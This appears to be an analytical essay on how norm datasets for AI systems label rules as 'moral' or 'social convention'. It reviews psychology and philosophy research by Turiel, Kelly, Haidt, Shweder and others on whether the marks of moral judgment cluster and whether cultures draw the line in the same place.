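Neither domain label works for spitting in the glass. A system may learn from a "social convention" label that the host's permission makes it acceptable, or from a "moral" label that it is wrong everywhere, and the students denied both. Recording the 71% result as "yes" is also a simplification, so a corpus should store the proportion of people who gave each answer.

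In the widow's case, the label "moral" may describe how residents of Bhubaneswar see the act, but it leaves out what they believe eating fish leads to and who holds the view. Americans the same researchers interviewed in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. A system that learned only that the rule was moral might advise a widow in Chicago against eating fish. The generality label could lead to the same mistake, since people in Bhubaneswar may well think the rule applies in Chicago too, so only the last column prevents it.

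The value of feature labels therefore depends on how many rules resemble the last two rows. If authority independence, generality and harm nearly always occur together, a builder who asks three separate questions about them learns little more than a single domain label would provide.

### What the labels cost

Labelling features of each rule could take a lot of work. Asking five people three extra questions about each of the 292,000 rules in *Social Chemistry 101* would produce about 4.4 million answers, nearly as many as the 4.5 million annotations the dataset already has. Asking the same questions in a second country would double the number of answers.

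Complicated questions also require trained annotators. Before admitting workers to the main task, *NormBank* gave them a qualifying test and 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 trial submissions. Median pay was $30 an hour. Even so, other people who checked a sample of the finished work rated only 55% of the situations fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in the annotators' backgrounds, which better training would not remove.

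Models could fill in some of the labels more cheaply. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) reports classifiers whose predictions correlated with human labels at 0.59 for a rule's severity and 0.44 for consensus, which matched or exceeded human performance. But a classifier trained on one population's answers would reproduce that population's views, so it could not replace asking people elsewhere.

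Some annotators also answer hypothetical questions poorly. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. A question about grounds might avoid some of this difficulty, because annotators would report a reason they already have instead of imagining another culture, but nobody appears to have tested this.

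Builders who use feature labels still need some theory to choose the features. Forbes and colleagues took five themes from moral foundations theory and left out the liberty/oppression theme, which the theory's proponents added later. A rule against controlling what one's partner wears would fit that theme better than any of the five.

Finally, someone has to decide what a system should do with the labels. Suppose a user says that spitting in glasses is fine at their table. The labels show that most people would still object, but not whether the system should defer to the user or to the majority. A dataset builder who leaves this open gives people who use the dataset later more choice, because they can combine feature labels into a "moral" tag if they want one but can't recover the separate features from a tag alone.

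*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, uses the expected-agreement label in *Social Chemistry 101* to divide the dataset into contested and consensus norms and bases its main analysis on 4,678 contested situations.

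## Whether the marks of a moral rule occur together

Suppose a dataset builder asks annotators whether an act would still be wrong with permission, whether it would be wrong elsewhere, and whether it harms or wrongs anyone. The three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The domain labels cover only two of these, "moral" for yes to all three and "social convention" for no to all three. A system that learns only the label will get at least one answer wrong for any act with one of the other six combinations.

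One claim is that authority independence and generality occur together. A second claim, which could be false even if the first is true, is that acts people regard as harmful or unjust have both marks, while other acts have neither.

### Moral judgment as a natural kind

Turiel took his criteria from a debate that philosophers never settled, so he needed some other reason to think they pick out moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one such reason the natural kind defence. A natural kind is a category, such as gold, whose members share a cluster of properties that occur together for a reason. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that scientists discover what makes something a member of such a category. They start with what look like obvious samples of gold and search for properties that most of them share and most other things lack. If they find a cluster, they can reasonably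 propose that those properties make something gold.

Turiel's group arguably did the same with moral judgment, starting from acts that seemed obviously moral or obviously conventional. If people's answers about permission and place do cluster, the group discovered what a moral judgment is, and the philosophers' disagreement matters less. Kelly and colleagues, who are critics of the moral/conventional task, first sketched this defence in 2007 and then argued that the evidence was against it.

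The philosopher Victor Kumar developed the defence in 2015. In Kumar's version, people who judge an act morally wrong typically consider the wrong serious, general, independent of authority and objective, where "objective" means that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. Kumar compares moral judgments to the members of a biological species, which resemble one another though some lack a typical feature. A judgment with three of the four features is an atypical moral judgment, and one with fewer is a borderline case at best.

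Kumar leaves harm off the list, arguing that a judgment can still be a moral one if people justify it by God's will or by the nature of rational agency. So Kumar defends only the first of the two claims, that the formal marks occur together.

A cluster theory predicts that people who learn that an act has one feature will expect the others. Kumar cites an experiment in which Smetana (1985) told young children about unfamiliar actions with nonsense names. Children who heard that an action was wrong both at home and at school tended to infer that it was also serious, and that it would be wrong whatever an authority said. This is good evidence for the prediction, though home and school are a narrow test of generality.

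Kumar does not think a few exceptions would refute the theory, because the clustering "is not supposed to be exceptionless". A critic would have to show that the features fail to occur together significantly more often than not. That standard is reasonable for a theory of this kind, but it makes the choice of examples very important.

### Whipping, spanking and other adult harms

Kelly and colleagues suspected that the cluster came from using easy examples. Almost all the harmful acts in earlier studies were things a child might do in a schoolyard, even when the participants were adults. Kelly and colleagues wrote stories about a wider range of harms and posted them online as a "Four Minute Morality Survey", which 1,635 unpaid adults completed.

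Each participant read one story, said whether the act was OK, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. On a second screen, they answered both questions again about the same act in different circumstances. In one story, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children, although the law and her principal forbid spanking. Participants were then asked to suppose that spanking was legal and the principal had left it up to her. Some participants saw the two versions in the opposite order.

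The table gives the percentage who said each act was OK, with both orders combined. The whipping figures for different centuries come from Kelly and Stich.

| Act | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Spanking a pupil | Forbidden: 5% | Permitted: 44% |
| Physically abusing commandos in a mock interrogation | Forbidden: 9% | Permitted: 58% |
| Hitting | Forbidden: 14% | Permitted: 52% |
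| Whipping | Forbidden: 6% | Permitted: 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | Forbidden: 1% | Permitted: 15% |
| Pulling hair | Forbidden: 4% | Permitted: 14% |
| Whipping a drunken sailor | In 2004: 10% | 300 years ago: 51% |
| Keeping slaves | American South: 7% | Ancient Greece and Rome: 11% |

At least 39% of the participants who read about the teacher must have changed their answer when the prohibition was lifted. For those people, whether spanking was acceptable depended on whether a rule prohibited it, as with clothing under a dress code.

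The other rows vary a great deal. A majority accepted the act with permission in only two of the six cases, the commandos and the hitting. For prisoner abuse and hair pulling, about 85% rejected the act even with permission. The slavery result is statistically significant, but the difference is only four percentage points, and nearly everyone condemned slavery in both places. Kelly and colleagues claim only that a substantial number of people depart from the expected pattern, which is true. A dataset builder would still label most of the six rules as authority independent.

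The two whipping rows are harder to fit under a domain label. In one group, 22% accepted whipping when an officer permitted it, while 51% of another group accepted it in an earlier century. If the two stories are comparable, most people think an officer's permission does not excuse a whipping, but only about half think the rule against it held 300 years ago. Turiel's classification has no name for that combination. The evidence is indirect, however. Each participant saw only one pair of stories, and none answered about both permission and the past, so the study cannot show whether the same person would judge the rule to have one mark but not the other.

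Critics have had other reasons for doubt. Kelly and colleagues report that the order of the stories affected the answers in all but three of their scenarios, and say it is unclear what to make of this. The whipping story set in the past also changed more than the date, because participants read that no law forbade whipping at the time and that almost everyone approved of it. Some of those who said it was "OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor" may have been excusing him because he lived when whipping was accepted.

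A bigger limitation is that Kelly and colleagues did not ask participants why an act was wrong. They assumed that participants would see all these acts as harmful transgressions. But someone who objected to the spanking only when it was forbidden may have thought that the teacher broke school rules without wronging the boy. That answer would then fit the conventional pattern.

Paulo Sousa, Jared Piazza and others have built an alternative theory, which they call deflationary, around this point. They argue that people treat a harmful act as wrong everywhere, regardless of local rules, when they see it as unjust. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021) tested this by comparing harmful acts that involved injustice with ones that did not. Participants often treated the unjust acts as objectively wrong, and wrong everywhere, but treated the other acts this way much less often.

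Several of the harms that Kelly and colleagues chose are punishments or training. The boy had been hitting other children, the sailor was drunk on watch, and the commandos were preparing for capture. A participant could easily think that these people were hurt without being wronged. If so, the three marks may still occur together, but with injustice as the third mark instead of harm. A dataset builder who asks annotators "Does this hurt anyone?" will get "yes" for a spanking from people who think it is fine, so "Does this wrong anyone?" is the better question.

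Kumar replies to the whipping result in two other ways. First, participants may have thought that the rule against whipping held 300 years ago, but that the need for discipline on a ship outweighed it. Second, moral rules only have to be more general than conventional ones, so they may cover many cultures and periods without covering all of them. The second reply is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking about the same range of places for both kinds of rule. The first is harder to accept without evidence, because a defender could explain away almost any failure of generality by supposing that another rule took priority.

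Kumar also cites a study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues (2010), which used offences suited to adults and found the usual difference between moral and conventional ones. Adult subject matter alone does not seem to stop the marks of a moral rule from occurring together.

### Harms long ago and far away

The next large test used acts that are hard to mistake for discipline. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America and the Pacific region, a Ukrainian village, and two cities in California. The seven stories in the study were about a theft, an unprovoked wife beating, a rape, a blow struck in revenge for an accident, a cheated customer, a false rumour and a bribed witness.

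The interviewers read each story aloud and checked that the participant had understood it. Participants rated the act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that an important local person had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. The analysis included only participants who had condemned the act in their first rating, on average 95% of the participants.

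In all seven societies, participants judged the acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed a trend in that direction that could have been due to chance. Fessler and colleagues call this pattern moral parochialism. They argue that it evolved because condemning a neighbour can improve one's reputation and deter bad treatment, whereas condemning a stranger in another century brings very little benefit.

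Piazza and Sousa objected that the results support Turiel, because only a minority of participants softened their judgment at all, and only a minority went from calling the act wrong to calling it acceptable. They thought the proper question was whether an act is wrong, yes or no.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that their theory predicts only that people will tend to condemn a distant rape or theft less, not that they will approve of it. When they reduced the ratings to two categories, the overall pattern remained, though it disappeared in one of the seven societies. People who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved of the act, more than nine to one when it happened in the distant past, and more than eleven to one when it happened in a distant place.

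Some of this imbalance may come from the scale. A participant who starts at "extremely bad" cannot go any higher, so careless or random answers would produce more decreases than increases. But Fessler and colleagues think the scale probably concealed many small reductions, because it had only two grades of badness.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Turiel's criteria concern whether an act remains wrong, and most participants thought it did. Parochialism concerns how strongly people condemn the act, and social domain theorists do not classify acts by strength of condemnation. A dataset builder could therefore accurately mark theft "yes" for generality, although any severity ratings they also collected would fall with distance.

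*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) repeated the test in Los Angeles and Seoul and found roughly comparable levels of parochialism in both. The softening of judgments is therefore a fairly reliable finding. It challenges the idea that distance makes no difference to moral judgment, but it is a much weaker objection to using a "moral" tag.

### Spitting in a glass at dinner

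Other researchers looked for harmless acts that have the marks of a moral violation. Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, predicted that disgusting table manners would be one example. He thinks emotion makes the rule against hitting seem independent of authority, so it should do the same for rules against disgusting acts.

Nichols gave participants stories about ordinary moral offences, ordinary breaches of convention, and disgusting behaviour. In one story, a dinner guest named Bill spits in his water glass before drinking from it. Participants tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts had announced that anyone could spit in their food or drink. They judged the spitting more like a moral offence than a breach of convention, but they justified their answers by disgust rather than harm.

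In a second experiment, Nichols measured how easily participants were disgusted. The more sensitive ones rated the disgusting acts as more serious and were less likely to say that the hosts' permission would make the acts acceptable.

Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) pointed out that Nichols had never asked whether anyone was harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when they repeated the spitting story and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71% of participants thought the other diners were. Those participants were more likely to say that spitting was wrong even if the hosts allowed it.

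Nichols's participants had answered the disgust questionnaire just after judging disgusting acts, which might have influenced their answers. Royzman and colleagues also had a different group complete it two weeks beforehand. In that group, sensitivity to disgust no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong without a rule or in a country that accepted it, and only their ratings of present harm did.

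The second experiment is better because it tests the emotion theory directly, and the theory fails. The 71% is harder to interpret. A guest who feels queasy for a moment counts as "negatively affected". Whether guests are affected also depends on their own standards, since diners who all spat in their glasses would presumably not mind. Some participants may have first decided that the act was wrong, then looked for a victim when the question prompted them to.

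Even if Royzman and colleagues are right about harm, they have not shown that all the marks of a moral rule occur together. Perceived harm may explain why Nichols's college students thought the hosts' permission did not make the act acceptable, but not why they didn't also think the rule applied everywhere.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the emotion theory, with a story about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals. They expected the story to arouse strong feelings, which, according to the theory, should lead people to judge the practice the same way everywhere. But 74% of participants called it OK in a foreign culture, and 56% called it OK in Northern California. The difference counts somewhat against Nichols, but the test is a poor one because most participants did not think the practice was wrong even close to home, so they had no condemnation to extend to other places.

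### Religious rules and incest

Some of the clearest exceptions come from Turiel and his colleagues. Nucci and Turiel (1993) interviewed children from several religious communities about the rules of their faith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Orthodox Jewish children said that various religious rules did not depend on authority but did not bind people outside the faith. These rules had no obvious connection with harm, justice or rights.

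A defender of the cluster could ask which authority the children had in mind. A child who believes that God made a rule may think that no human can cancel it, yet still regard it as entirely dependent on God's command. The rule would then be a kind of convention. This is reasonable as psychology but of little use to someone labelling data, who needs to know whether permission from a parent or a host changes the verdict. For these children, it presumably did not.

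Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) asked American high school and college students about killing and rape, and about four issues the researchers called nonprototypical: abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Students who objected to abortion often cited harm to the unborn child, and many who objected to pornography cited harm too. These reasons therefore fitted domain theory, even if other people disagreed with the students about the facts.

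Incest was an exception, because the first two marks of a moral rule occurred together without the third. Many students said that incest was wrong, that it would be wrong in other countries, and that the law had no bearing on this. But they typically justified their view by appealing to what is psychologically normal, to biological or religious order, or to custom.

Turiel and colleagues recognized that their own test would classify these judgments as moral, but they chose to reserve the word for prototypical cases, which involve harm, unfairness or a violation of rights without a strong competing concern. Ten years earlier, Turiel had co-written a chapter insisting that the meaning of "morality" is discovered and not stipulated. Reserving the word this way looks very much like stipulating its meaning, and it excludes the cases that could show the definition to be wrong.

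The incest result is less of a problem for Kumar, who does not expect moral judgments to concern harm. He would count the judgment that incest is wrong everywhere, whatever the law permits, as a moral one. The researchers also inferred the absence of harm from the students' reasons instead of asking about it directly. The spitting experiments make it unsafe to assume that the students would have said nobody was hurt.

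Kelly and Stich later predicted that most Americans would call sibling incest wrong regardless of what any authority said about it. They wrote that they knew of no study in this tradition that had asked about incest, but Turiel's group had published one 17 years earlier, and its results largely matched Kelly and Stich's prediction.

### Matching offences for seriousness

Alternatively, the marks may occur together only because both follow from how serious an offence seems. Fitton and Dowker reported evidence for this in a 2002 conference paper. When they matched moral and conventional offences for seriousness, children tended to consider the conventional rules more obligatory than the moral ones. The philosopher David Shoemaker cited the result in 2011 as a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the task.

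By contrast, Stich cites answers in which wearing pajamas to school seemed more serious than stealing a pencil. The pajamas still counted as the conventional case, so seriousness and authority independence apparently don't always occur together. This is a difficulty for Kumar, whose cluster includes both. A published experiment on this question would be stronger evidence than either result.

### What each outcome would mean for a domain label

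The table collects the main exceptions. None of these acts received a plain "yes" or "no" on all three marks.

| Act and participants | Wrong even if permitted? | Wrong elsewhere or in the past? | Seen as harmful or unjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking religious rules (Orthodox Jewish children) | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Spitting in one's glass (American college students) | Yes | No | Disputed |
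| Incest (many American students) | Yes | Yes | Not according to their reasons |
| Spanking a pupil (adults online) | No, for 44% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Whipping (adults online, two separate groups) | Yes, for 78% | No, for 51% | Not asked |

The exceptions are real, but nobody knows how common they are. Social domain theorists chose acts they considered clear cases, and their critics looked for counterexamples, so neither set of examples shows how often the marks occur together among the rules in a norm dataset. A dataset builder could find out at modest cost by drawing a few hundred rules at random from *Social Chemistry 101*, asking annotators the three questions about each, and counting how often each combination of answers occurs.

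To justify a single label, the share of rules with all three marks or none would have to be high. If the marks were unrelated and each applied to half of all rules, that share would be a quarter. A share of 60% would therefore be strong evidence that the marks cluster, but a dataset that relied on a single label would still misdescribe two rules in five. Kumar could be right about moral judgment even if a domain label is a poor way to store rules.

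If well over 90% of the rules had all three marks or none, a domain label would be enough, and the builder could flag the rest as exceptions.

Authority independence and generality might instead occur together while harm varies separately, as the judgments about incest suggest. A system could then correctly infer from a "moral" tag that neither permission nor a change of country affects the verdict, but the builder would need a second tag to record whether anyone is wronged.

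If authority independence often occurred without generality, the domain label would be a poor guide to whether a rule applies in other places and times, and each rule would need a note of whom it binds. This is the most common pattern among the published exceptions. Religious rules and the rules in the spitting and probably the whipping cases have limited scope, even though permission does not lift them. A builder who can add only one tag besides the domain label should therefore choose scope.

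Finally, permission might change the verdict on many harmful acts, as it did for spanking. If so, neither "moral" nor "conventional" would be a reliable label for those rules, and the dataset builder would have to record each feature separately.

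## Whether cultures draw the line in the same place

Even if the features that mark a rule as moral always occurred together, one community might see all of them in a rule and another might see none. Whether a rule was tagged "moral" would then depend on the annotators as well as the rule.

There is little sign that cultures draw the line differently for the simplest offences. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) cites studies from Nigeria, Korea, the Virgin Islands and an Amish-Mennonite community in the United States in which participants distinguished moral offences from conventional ones much as Turiel predicted. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most studies by Turiel's school used acts that seemed plainly harmful or plainly harmless to Western researchers, who did not ask the participants whether they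 agreed. The main dispute is about rules on food, dress, mourning and sex.

### Fish and haircuts in Bhubaneswar

*Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), a later edition of a 1987 study, describes interviews with adults and with children aged five to thirteen. Some came from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar, India, and the others from Jewish and Christian families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago.

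Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller asked both groups about 39 acts, including a man kicking a dog that is sleeping on the road, an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, and the earlier example of a widow eating fish. Both groups treated kicking the dog as a moral offence. The Americans saw nothing wrong with the haircut or the fish, but the Indians judged both to be serious offences and gave answers that Shweder classed as moral. He and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention.

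*The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (Kagan and Lamb 1987) printed the study with a long reply by Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the reply argued that the two groups had the same idea of morality but different beliefs about what the acts would cause. Residents of Bhubaneswar thought that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also thought that eating fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite, which could lead her to offend her husband's spirit. Americans would presumably also condemn a widow who knowingly tormented her husband.

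This explains the fish and the haircut well, and Shweder himself had recorded the belief about the father's soul. It is less convincing as a general defence of Turiel's theory, because a community that has enforced a rule for centuries will often have a story about what happens to people who break it. A theorist who looks for a belief in harm after the fact will usually find one. Researchers can test the explanation only by asking participants about harm.

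Turiel and his co-authors also questioned Shweder's method. Shweder's American participants gave fewer conventional answers than Americans had given in Turiel's own studies, so his questions may have made every rule look moral. Stich finds large differences between the two sets of questions. Shweder asked whether the act was a sin, how serious it was, whether it would be wrong in private and whether someone should stop or punish the offender, and Turiel's test includes none of these questions. Shweder did ask whether most people in a society could change the practice, but not whether the act would be wrong at another time or with an authority's permission.

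### Harmless offences in Brazil and Philadelphia

Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias designed their study to answer both objections. They wrote stories about acts that would offend people without hurting anyone, and asked every participant, "Is anyone hurt by what [the actor] did?"

In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. A third is about a son who breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave, and a fourth is about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret. A fifth, given only to adults, is about a man who has sex with a supermarket chicken before he cooks and eats it. For comparison, Haidt and colleagues included stories about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule and a man who eats with his hands.

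They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poorer northeast. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children aged ten to twelve from a high social class, and the same numbers from a low one. The adults from the high social class were all university students.

To test generality, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often did the act and one where they never did, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. The table gives the percentage of adults who said one was bad.

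| Act | Recife, low class | Recife, high class | Porto Alegre, low class | Porto Alegre, high class | Philadelphia, low class | Philadelphia, high class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a boy off a swing | 83 | 50 | 87 | 60 | 87 | 67 |
| Ignoring a school uniform rule | 40 | 14 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Five offensive acts, average | 70 | 26 | 64 | 29 | 63 | 14 |
| The same five, counting only answers that the act was harmless but bothersome | 76 | 33 | 79 | 28 | 60 | 10 |

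For the offensive acts, social classes within a city differed by at least 35 percentage points, while the same class differed between cities by at most 15. Students in Philadelphia responded to these acts more like students in Recife than like poorer people in their own city.

The last row matters most for Turiel's reply. If the groups had disagreed only about who gets hurt, the gaps should have shrunk once Haidt and colleagues excluded everyone who saw a victim. Instead, the gap between poorer adults in Recife and students in Philadelphia grew from 56 points to 66.

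Participants also gave different reasons. Shweder later proposed that people talk about morality in terms of harm, rights and freedom; duty and respect; or purity and sin. Philadelphia students appealed to harm, rights or freedom in 59% of their answers, but poorer adults in Recife did so in 15%. They more often mentioned duty and respect, or simply restated the rule. Some of this difference follows from the verdicts, because a student who defended the woman's freedom to cut up her own flag would count toward the 59%.

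The claim that class mattered more than city holds for adults but is less clear for children. High-class children called one custom bad in 82% of the offensive cases in Recife, but only 25% in Philadelphia. This gap is wider than the one between classes in any of the three cities.

Class also had no reliable effect on how sharply people separated the swing-pushing from the uniform and eating with one's hands. Haidt and colleagues gave 100 points to participants who thought only the swing-pushing was bad everywhere, and 0 to those who treated all three acts alike. Children averaged 72 and 57 points in the two Philadelphia groups, but 17 and 25 in Recife. The score for the poorer Recife children was not reliably above zero. So adults' views of the offensive acts differed more by class than by city, while people's answers about the standard moral and conventional examples differed by city.

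The groups also differed in ways that make the cause hard to identify. In Philadelphia, all the high-class participants were white and all the low-class ones were Black. The researchers recruited poorer adults outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia, at a night school in Recife, and in Porto Alegre among the maids, gardeners and other workers in the homes of participating students. These details matter little for the conclusion that groups differ, but the differences attributed to class may reflect education, religion or race.

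### The punishment question

Haidt and colleagues counted a judgment as fully moral if the participant said that the custom was bad in any country and that someone should stop or punish the person. Social domain theorists object to the second requirement and leave punishment out of their own classification.

The data support this objection. Among poorer Philadelphia adults, 83% wanted someone to stop or punish the boy who ignored the uniform rule, but only 10% thought it unreasonable for a country to have a different custom. A dataset builder who used punishment as a sign of morality would therefore misclassify the uniform rule as moral.

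But the class gap in the table comes from the generality question alone, so dropping the punishment question would not change it. A more serious omission is that Haidt and colleagues did not ask about authority independence. Their results show that many people think eating a pet dog is wrong in any country, but not whether they would still think so if an authority permitted it.

### Reflective thinking and social class

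Royzman, Landy and Goodwin offered a different explanation of the class gap in 2014. They suspected that less reflective people do not set aside the rules of their own society as readily. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, these people were more likely to say that pajamas at work would be wrong even where everyone had agreed to allow them. The experiment measured reflective thinking with three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer.

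Among 572 American adults, those who did worse on the puzzles were more likely to say that a brother and sister kissing would be wrong even in a country that had agreed to allow it. Puzzle scores were unrelated to judgments about selling fake concert tickets, which cheats buyers whatever the local customs. The researchers suggested that "cognitive limitations" had led Haidt's poorer participants to call more acts wrong everywhere, since other research had linked poverty to worse performance on such tests.

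The Stanford Encyclopedia advises scepticism, mainly because Royzman and colleagues did not compare people from different classes. The correlation for pajamas was also small (−0.14, or about 2% of the variation in answers) and was not significant in a second sample of 126 people.

If reflection matters only for acts whose harm depends on local rules, rich and poor should have agreed about the girl who pushes a boy off a swing. But in Haidt's own data, poorer adults in all three cities were at least 20 percentage points more likely to say that a custom of doing this was bad. Students may be reluctant to criticise foreign countries, even over something that hurts a child. That reluctance would also explain part of the larger gap for the offensive acts.

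Reflective thinking may still be worth measuring in annotators, but the evidence does not justify discounting the answers of poorer annotators as mistakes.

### Mongolia and China

*Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016) reports a study in Mongolia that avoided the omissions in Haidt's by asking about harm and using Turiel's criterion questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this study and another that Berniūnas and colleagues published in 2020 used acts such as eating a pet dog, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants said that many of the acts harmed nobody, yet answered the criterion questions as people typically do for moral violations. This is the best evidence that some communities treat acts they consider harmless as moral violations, although two studies from one research group cannot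 show how common this is.

Chinese is an especially useful case for dataset builders because its words divide up conduct differently from English words. Translators usually render "moral" as *daode*, while *wenming* means "civilised" or "cultured". With the negative *bu*, the terms mean roughly "immoral" and "uncultured". Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, found that Americans' typical examples of immoral and uncultured behaviour differed from each other much more than Chinese speakers' examples of *bu daode* and *bu wenming* behaviour did.

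Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) cite a study by Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2015), in which Chinese participants thought *bu daode* a better description of spitting in the street than of killing people. The participants may have found the term too mild for killing, or too closely tied to manners, since they surely did not consider spitting worse.

A builder who translated a "moral" tag as *daode* would therefore be asking Chinese annotators a different question. Turiel's test reduces this problem because it avoids the word "moral". Berniūnas and colleagues put questions like Turiel's to 566 students in Shenyang, in northeastern China. Each student judged whether each of three acts was wrong, whether it would be wrong if their society and people they respected accepted it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Students also rated possible reasons from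 1 to 7.

| Act | Wrong even if their own society accepted it | Also wrong in a country that accepted it | Causes suffering (average, 1–7) | Is uncultured (average, 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing a disabled person | 98% | 95% | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Spitting at a bus stop | 95% | 87% | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Copying answers in an exam | 86% | 72% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Talking loudly on a bus | 76% | 48% | 4.0 | 5.9 |
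| Hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler | 72% | 58% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Disobeying an order to dress professionally at work | 63% | 39% | 2.8 | 3.8 |

More students judged spitting to be wrong everywhere than judged cheating in an exam to be wrong everywhere. Across the study's 21 acts, how uncultured students considered an act best predicted whether they judged it wrong everywhere. Harm was a weaker predictor, and fairness did not reliably predict these judgments.

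Berniūnas and colleagues suggest that a sharp line between morals and conventions may be a product of Western thought and the English language, but their results are too weak to show this. The study had no comparison group, and an American sample might also have condemned spitting at a bus stop. Students also tended to agree that spitting disregards other people's interests (average rating 5.7), so a social domain theorist could call it a mixed case. The students did distinguish between rules, since only 5% thought it wrong everywhere to wear revealing clothes in the street.

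The dress order at work is a harder case for Turiel's theory. On average, students did not think disobeying it caused suffering or was unfair, yet 63% said disobeying would be wrong even if the people around them accepted it. But the question was about common opinion, not the employer's permission. Some students may have thought an intern should obey the boss whatever everyone else thinks, but that the boss could cancel the order.

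*Moralization East and West* used similar criteria with Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants. The Chinese participants gave the moral pattern only slightly more often than the others for the kinds of offence that Haidt's later theory covers, such as harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Countries may therefore differ little on many rules, even if they differ a lot on a few.

### One rule, two annotator pools

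Suppose a dataset builder tags a rule "moral" when most annotators say breaking it would be bad in any country, and "social convention" otherwise. The builder hires two pools of annotators, whose answers match those of two of Haidt's groups of 30 children.

| Act | Low-class Recife children who said it was bad anywhere | Their label | High-class Philadelphia children who said so | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
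| Pushing a boy off a swing | 100% | Moral | 63% | Moral |
| Ignoring a school uniform rule | 87% | Moral | 3% | Social convention |
| Eating with one's hands | 80% | Moral | 10% | Social convention |

A system trained on the Recife labels might tell a pupil at a school with no uniform that wearing ordinary clothes is wrong even there. One trained on the Philadelphia labels would not, but it would misjudge how most of the Recife children think about uniforms.

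Merging the pools does not solve the problem, because the label would then depend on how many children came from each city. With 30 children from each, 45% would say that ignoring the uniform rule is bad anywhere, and the label would be "social convention". If there were twice as many children from Recife as from Philadelphia and each group answered as before, the figure would be 59% and the label would be "moral".

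A pooled corpus would also hide the disagreement. Majorities in both groups, 97% in Recife and 63% in Philadelphia, wanted someone to stop or punish the boy without a uniform. A single verdict of "bad" would probably fit both groups, but it wouldn't show that they disagreed about other schools.

Some of the gap may come from the interview itself. In pilot tests, many children condemned everything, and Haidt and colleagues worried that the children were trying to look good. So the researchers first taught every child that some foreign customs are fine and others, such as slavery, are bad. If the lesson worked less well in Recife, the labels would partly reflect how children there talk to adults.

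Tagging each rule with a country, as NormAd-Eti does, would also miss much of the variation. In Philadelphia, 57% of poorer adults but only 7% of university students thought eating the family dog was wrong everywhere. The workers who wrote and labelled *Social Chemistry 101* were overwhelmingly long-term residents of the United States, but residence alone does not show which of these two groups they resemble. Dataset builders would also have to record education or class, and publish enough of this data for later users to compare groups.

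### Different beliefs or different values

When two annotator pools disagree about a rule, a dataset builder can ask each annotator whether the act harms anyone, and whom, and then compare only annotators who gave the same answer about harm. If the disagreement disappears, the pools probably differ in what they believe the act causes. If it remains, beliefs about harm can't fully explain it.

The table shows how this would work, using invented answers from two pools of 100 people each.

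| Who says the act is wrong everywhere | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| **A widow eating fish**, all annotators | 74 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Those who think it harms someone | 72 of 80 | 9 of 10 |
| Those who think it harms nobody | 2 of 20 | 9 of 90 |
| **Eating a dead pet dog**, all annotators | 74 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Those who think it harms someone | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Those who think it harms nobody | 56 of 80 | 9 of 90 |

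Pool A would label both acts "moral" and pool B would label both "social convention", by identical margins. But the pools disagree about the fish only because most of pool A thinks it causes harm. In both pools, 90% of those who see harm condemn the act wherever it happens, and so do 10% of those who see none. Turiel, Killen and Helwig thought this had happened in Bhubaneswar and Chicago. With the dog, 70% of those in pool A who see no harm still condemn the act wherever it happens, compared with 10% in pool B. The adults Haidt studied in Recife and Philadelphia were closer to this second pattern.

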